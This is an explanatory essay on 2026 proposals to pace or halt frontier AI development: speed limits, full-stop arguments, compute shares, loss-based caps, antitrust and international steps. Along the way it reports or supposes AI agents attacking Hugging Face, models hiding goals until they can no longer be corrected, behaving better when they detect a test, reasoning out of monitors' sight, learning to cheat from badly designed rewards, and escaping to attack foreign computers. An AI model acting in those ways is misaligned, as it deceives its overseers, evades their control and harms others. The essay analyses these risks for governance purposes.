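In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded an AI company the same year.

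Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The pause was supposed to give researchers time to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. But the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

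In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down, since the letter asked only for the ability to do so. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many employees wanted an immediate slowdown.

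By September Amodei had come to want a slowdown. AI development had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed embedded evaluators, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination as possible with authoritarian governments.

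In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He proposes a legal "speed limit" instead. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

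The company also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) that this research will let the company make up some of the lost time.

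### The case for a full stop

Advocates of a full stop think slowing down leaves most of the danger in place. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's plan amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop.

Slowing development helps only if developers see a danger in time to avoid it, and they have often failed to predict what a new model will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked of OpenAI's published training figures that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point.

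Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train models instead of designing them, so they can't set a model's goals precisely or check what those goals are. A model might behave well while people can still correct it and pursue different goals once they can't. If that model were far more capable than people, the first serious failure could kill everyone, and nobody could learn from it as aircraft makers learn from crashes. This would be true whichever country built the model, so they want a worldwide ban, and suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

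In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed the statement.

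A draft treaty from the same year proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt both large training runs and research likely to produce dangerous advances. It would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and rely on inspectors to track chips and check how their owners use them. People could keep using existing AI that is safe, and the halt would end once development could resume without the risk of catastrophe.

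A full stop would be simpler to enforce than pacing in some ways. Any large training run would be a violation, whereas under pacing, inspectors would have to judge whether a permitted run had exceeded the limit. Companies would also have less reason to keep buying chips and hiring researchers to prepare for the next increase in the limit.

A full stop would require strong containment. Inspectors would have to find clusters as small as a few hundred chips, and governments would have to restrict published research. Supporters of a stop can reply that a small secret project would start far behind the frontier, and that a government afraid of extinction has its own reason to comply. That reply holds only if the American and Chinese governments both fear AI more than falling behind, and President Trump has resisted even a slowdown.

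Amodei and Häggström disagree largely about how likely a disaster is. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks "very small". Häggström thinks Amodei's plan will probably end in human extinction. Anyone who agrees with Häggström will give little weight to the diseases AI might cure, since the patients would probably not live to benefit.

They also disagree about whether a company should stop alone. Häggström supports what advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have also defended it, while the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it.

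According to Amodei, if the leading company stopped and nothing else changed, the next one would catch up within a few months. So the case for one company stopping by itself depends mostly on raising awareness. A company that gave up its lead and most of its future revenue might convince a government that the danger was real.

### Four ways to pace American companies

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for the US government to pace AI development. Lifland and colleagues think the government could start almost immediately, though preparation would make pacing cheaper and more effective. They would generally begin with the simplest option and move towards better but more difficult ones.

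#### A temporary pause

Under a pause, companies would have to stop making frontier models more capable, including models they use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce a rule that allows training to resume.

A company could evade the rule by selling computing power to a friendly customer that did the research for it. Researchers could also keep working out better algorithms on paper, then use them all when the pause ended. Capabilities would then jump, and the pause would have gained less time than it seemed to.

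#### Minimum shares of computing power

Companies would have to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve outside customers, 70% in the example, and another 25% for safety research. They would have to publish all the code and results from that research, with few exceptions, so any discovery that made models more capable would also help their competitors. Auditors therefore wouldn't need to decide whether the research was really about safety.

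This leaves 5% for everything else. A company that now spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would have to cut that share by more than nine-tenths. But for a developer with a million chips, 5% is still 50,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about eight weeks.

A company could also achieve more with the 5% each year. If it doubled its chips in a year and its algorithms became six times as efficient, it could achieve twelve times as much with the same share. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

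Publication wouldn't prevent all evasion either. Some safety research makes models more useful, as happened with training on human feedback, and a company might choose such projects deliberately. It could also train its next models using what it learns from the problems customers bring to its current ones.

#### A delay before models may do AI research

A rule could bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time after it finishes training, perhaps nine months. This would slow recursive self-improvement and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. Amodei's delay of 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's delay of 14 days are shorter versions of the same rule.

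A waiting period slows development less than its length suggests, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster. A company that waits 14 days to use it loses little more than one day of progress, and one that waits 90 days loses about eight. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and a much larger effect if self-improvement accelerates sharply.

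Häggström calculates that Anthropic's rule would delay development by 84 days over six generations of models. He assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

A company could get round the rule by distilling a new model's abilities into an older one, then using the older one for the research. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat the retrained model as new. Companies might also release improvements as a series of small updates and dispute which update started the period set by the rule. Auditors would have to decide whether an employee who asked the new model to fix a software bug was doing AI research.

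#### A cap on assessed risk

The government would set a maximum level of risk, and outside assessors would judge whether each company stayed below it. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if officials can run it competently. A company with strong evidence of safety could move quickly, and companies would have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient.

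Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk a month. This is laxer than it may sound, since a company that stayed exactly at the limit would create a risk of about 11% over a year.

Nobody can measure such a risk directly. A company could choose a lenient assessor or withhold damaging evidence, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Lifland and colleagues also warn that a limit based on subjective judgment offers less protection against a malicious or incompetent government.

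### Pretraining loss as a limit

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it. On 22 November Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before its later training. The model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came at position *i*, then:

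loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's perplexity is about 2.5, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732 and a perplexity of about 2.1.

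Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to go past a limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

The limit could matter soon. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about eleven weeks and to 0.68 in four months.

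Loss is useful because it summarises broad ability in one number, and models don't reach a top score on it as they do on ordinary tests. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they can treat a low figure as an early sign that a model may have abilities nobody has tested for yet.

Companies can't yet compare their figures, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 240, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. The companies would still have to test their models on the same text, and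 that text must not have been in any of the models' training data.

#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself, mainly because it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, shows how large that gain can be. The table uses figures from 机器之心 and from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

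| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models predict text equally well, yet their scores rise by ten points. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss can indicate a model's likely minimum capability, but not its maximum.

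The history of the index supports him. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the index's top score began growing faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that laws built around larger pretraining runs might miss gains made in other ways.

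Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate a limit on loss. A developer could change the last stage of pretraining, or train the model partly on another objective, to make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

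Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Companies would probably train smaller models and then use much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. When Anthropic ran automated audits on four recent models that had the same training after pretraining, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to suspect it was being tested, which might have improved its score.

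OpenAI has the opposite concern, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't see it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects AI monitors to improve as well. It is still unclear which effect is larger. This matters a great deal because limiting the safer stage of training would push companies towards the riskier one.

#### Using several measures

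Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models. He and Pachocki disagree less than their dispute suggests, since Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

A capability index has its own weaknesses. Developers can calculate it only after training a model, when an employee could already use the model for research or an intruder could steal it. The result also depends on the tools and computing time the testers give the model, and the tests become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

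Training loss and capability scores suit different stages of development. A company could agree to stop training and call in evaluators when the model's loss fell below a set level. A capability score could then determine whether the company may use the finished model for research, though neither measure would show that the model was safe.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

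The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

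The antitrust risk depends on how companies slow down. A company that delays its own model, as Anthropic did, is fairly safe because it hasn't made an agreement with a competitor. Companies that obey a law are also fairly safe, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask for a law. A limit that companies set among themselves, as Pachocki suggests, carries more risk, even if their motive is safety.

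An antitrust exemption would remove that risk, but companies might use safety meetings to discuss prices or divide up customers. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, which might be enough for a narrow agreement on testing.

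### China and the investors

Critics of slowing AI development fear that China would overtake the United States. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills, including one on chip security. Lifland and colleagues add that weaker American models would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

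These replies are convincing if the delay lasts only weeks. Chinese open-weight models trail by only a few months, so a year's delay would have to slow Chinese developers almost as much as American ones, or come with an agreement with China. A mutual limit would be better for both countries if each could verify the other's compliance, but neither has shown that it would accept the necessary inspections.

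Commercial pressure has already weakened pacing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to investor pressure. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the measures, so investors evidently weren't alarmed, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

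ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's September appeal with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Competitors aren't slowing down either. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

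Amodei proposes a law that binds every frontier company, so that none loses customers by being careful. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws, and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm even when the companies comply with the law. Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders support AI legislation, which improves the chances of such a bill reaching the president.

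Häggström argues that Anthropic should not wait for its competitors to slow down first, because a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay that outcome whether or not anyone else does.

### Abuse of the power to stop

A government that can halt a training run can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. This concern is realistic, since in June 2026 American officials used export rules written for other purposes to cut off access to Fable 5 over what Anthropic considered a minor flaw.

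A numerical limit that applies to every company gives officials less discretion than a judgment about risk, but companies can evade it more easily. A legislature could also require officials to publish their reasons, let companies appeal to a court, and make the power expire unless lawmakers renew it. These safeguards take time, which matters if a dangerous training run is already under way.

A pacing law should also cover the government's own projects. If it stopped private companies but exempted the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the most capable models would end up with the organisations that outsiders find hardest to inspect.

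### International steps in 2026

Governments have so far agreed to share warnings but not to slow down. In September, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this in a footnote to the November essay. The hotline doesn't limit anyone's development, but if an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, officials could use the hotline to explain that the attack was not deliberate.

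On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call does not cover all the leading developers.

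Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot force them to do so. A year is quick for a treaty, but if the loss of OpenAI's models keeps falling at its recent rate, they will pass through the range that worries Pachocki by the spring of 2027, well before Guterres's deadline.
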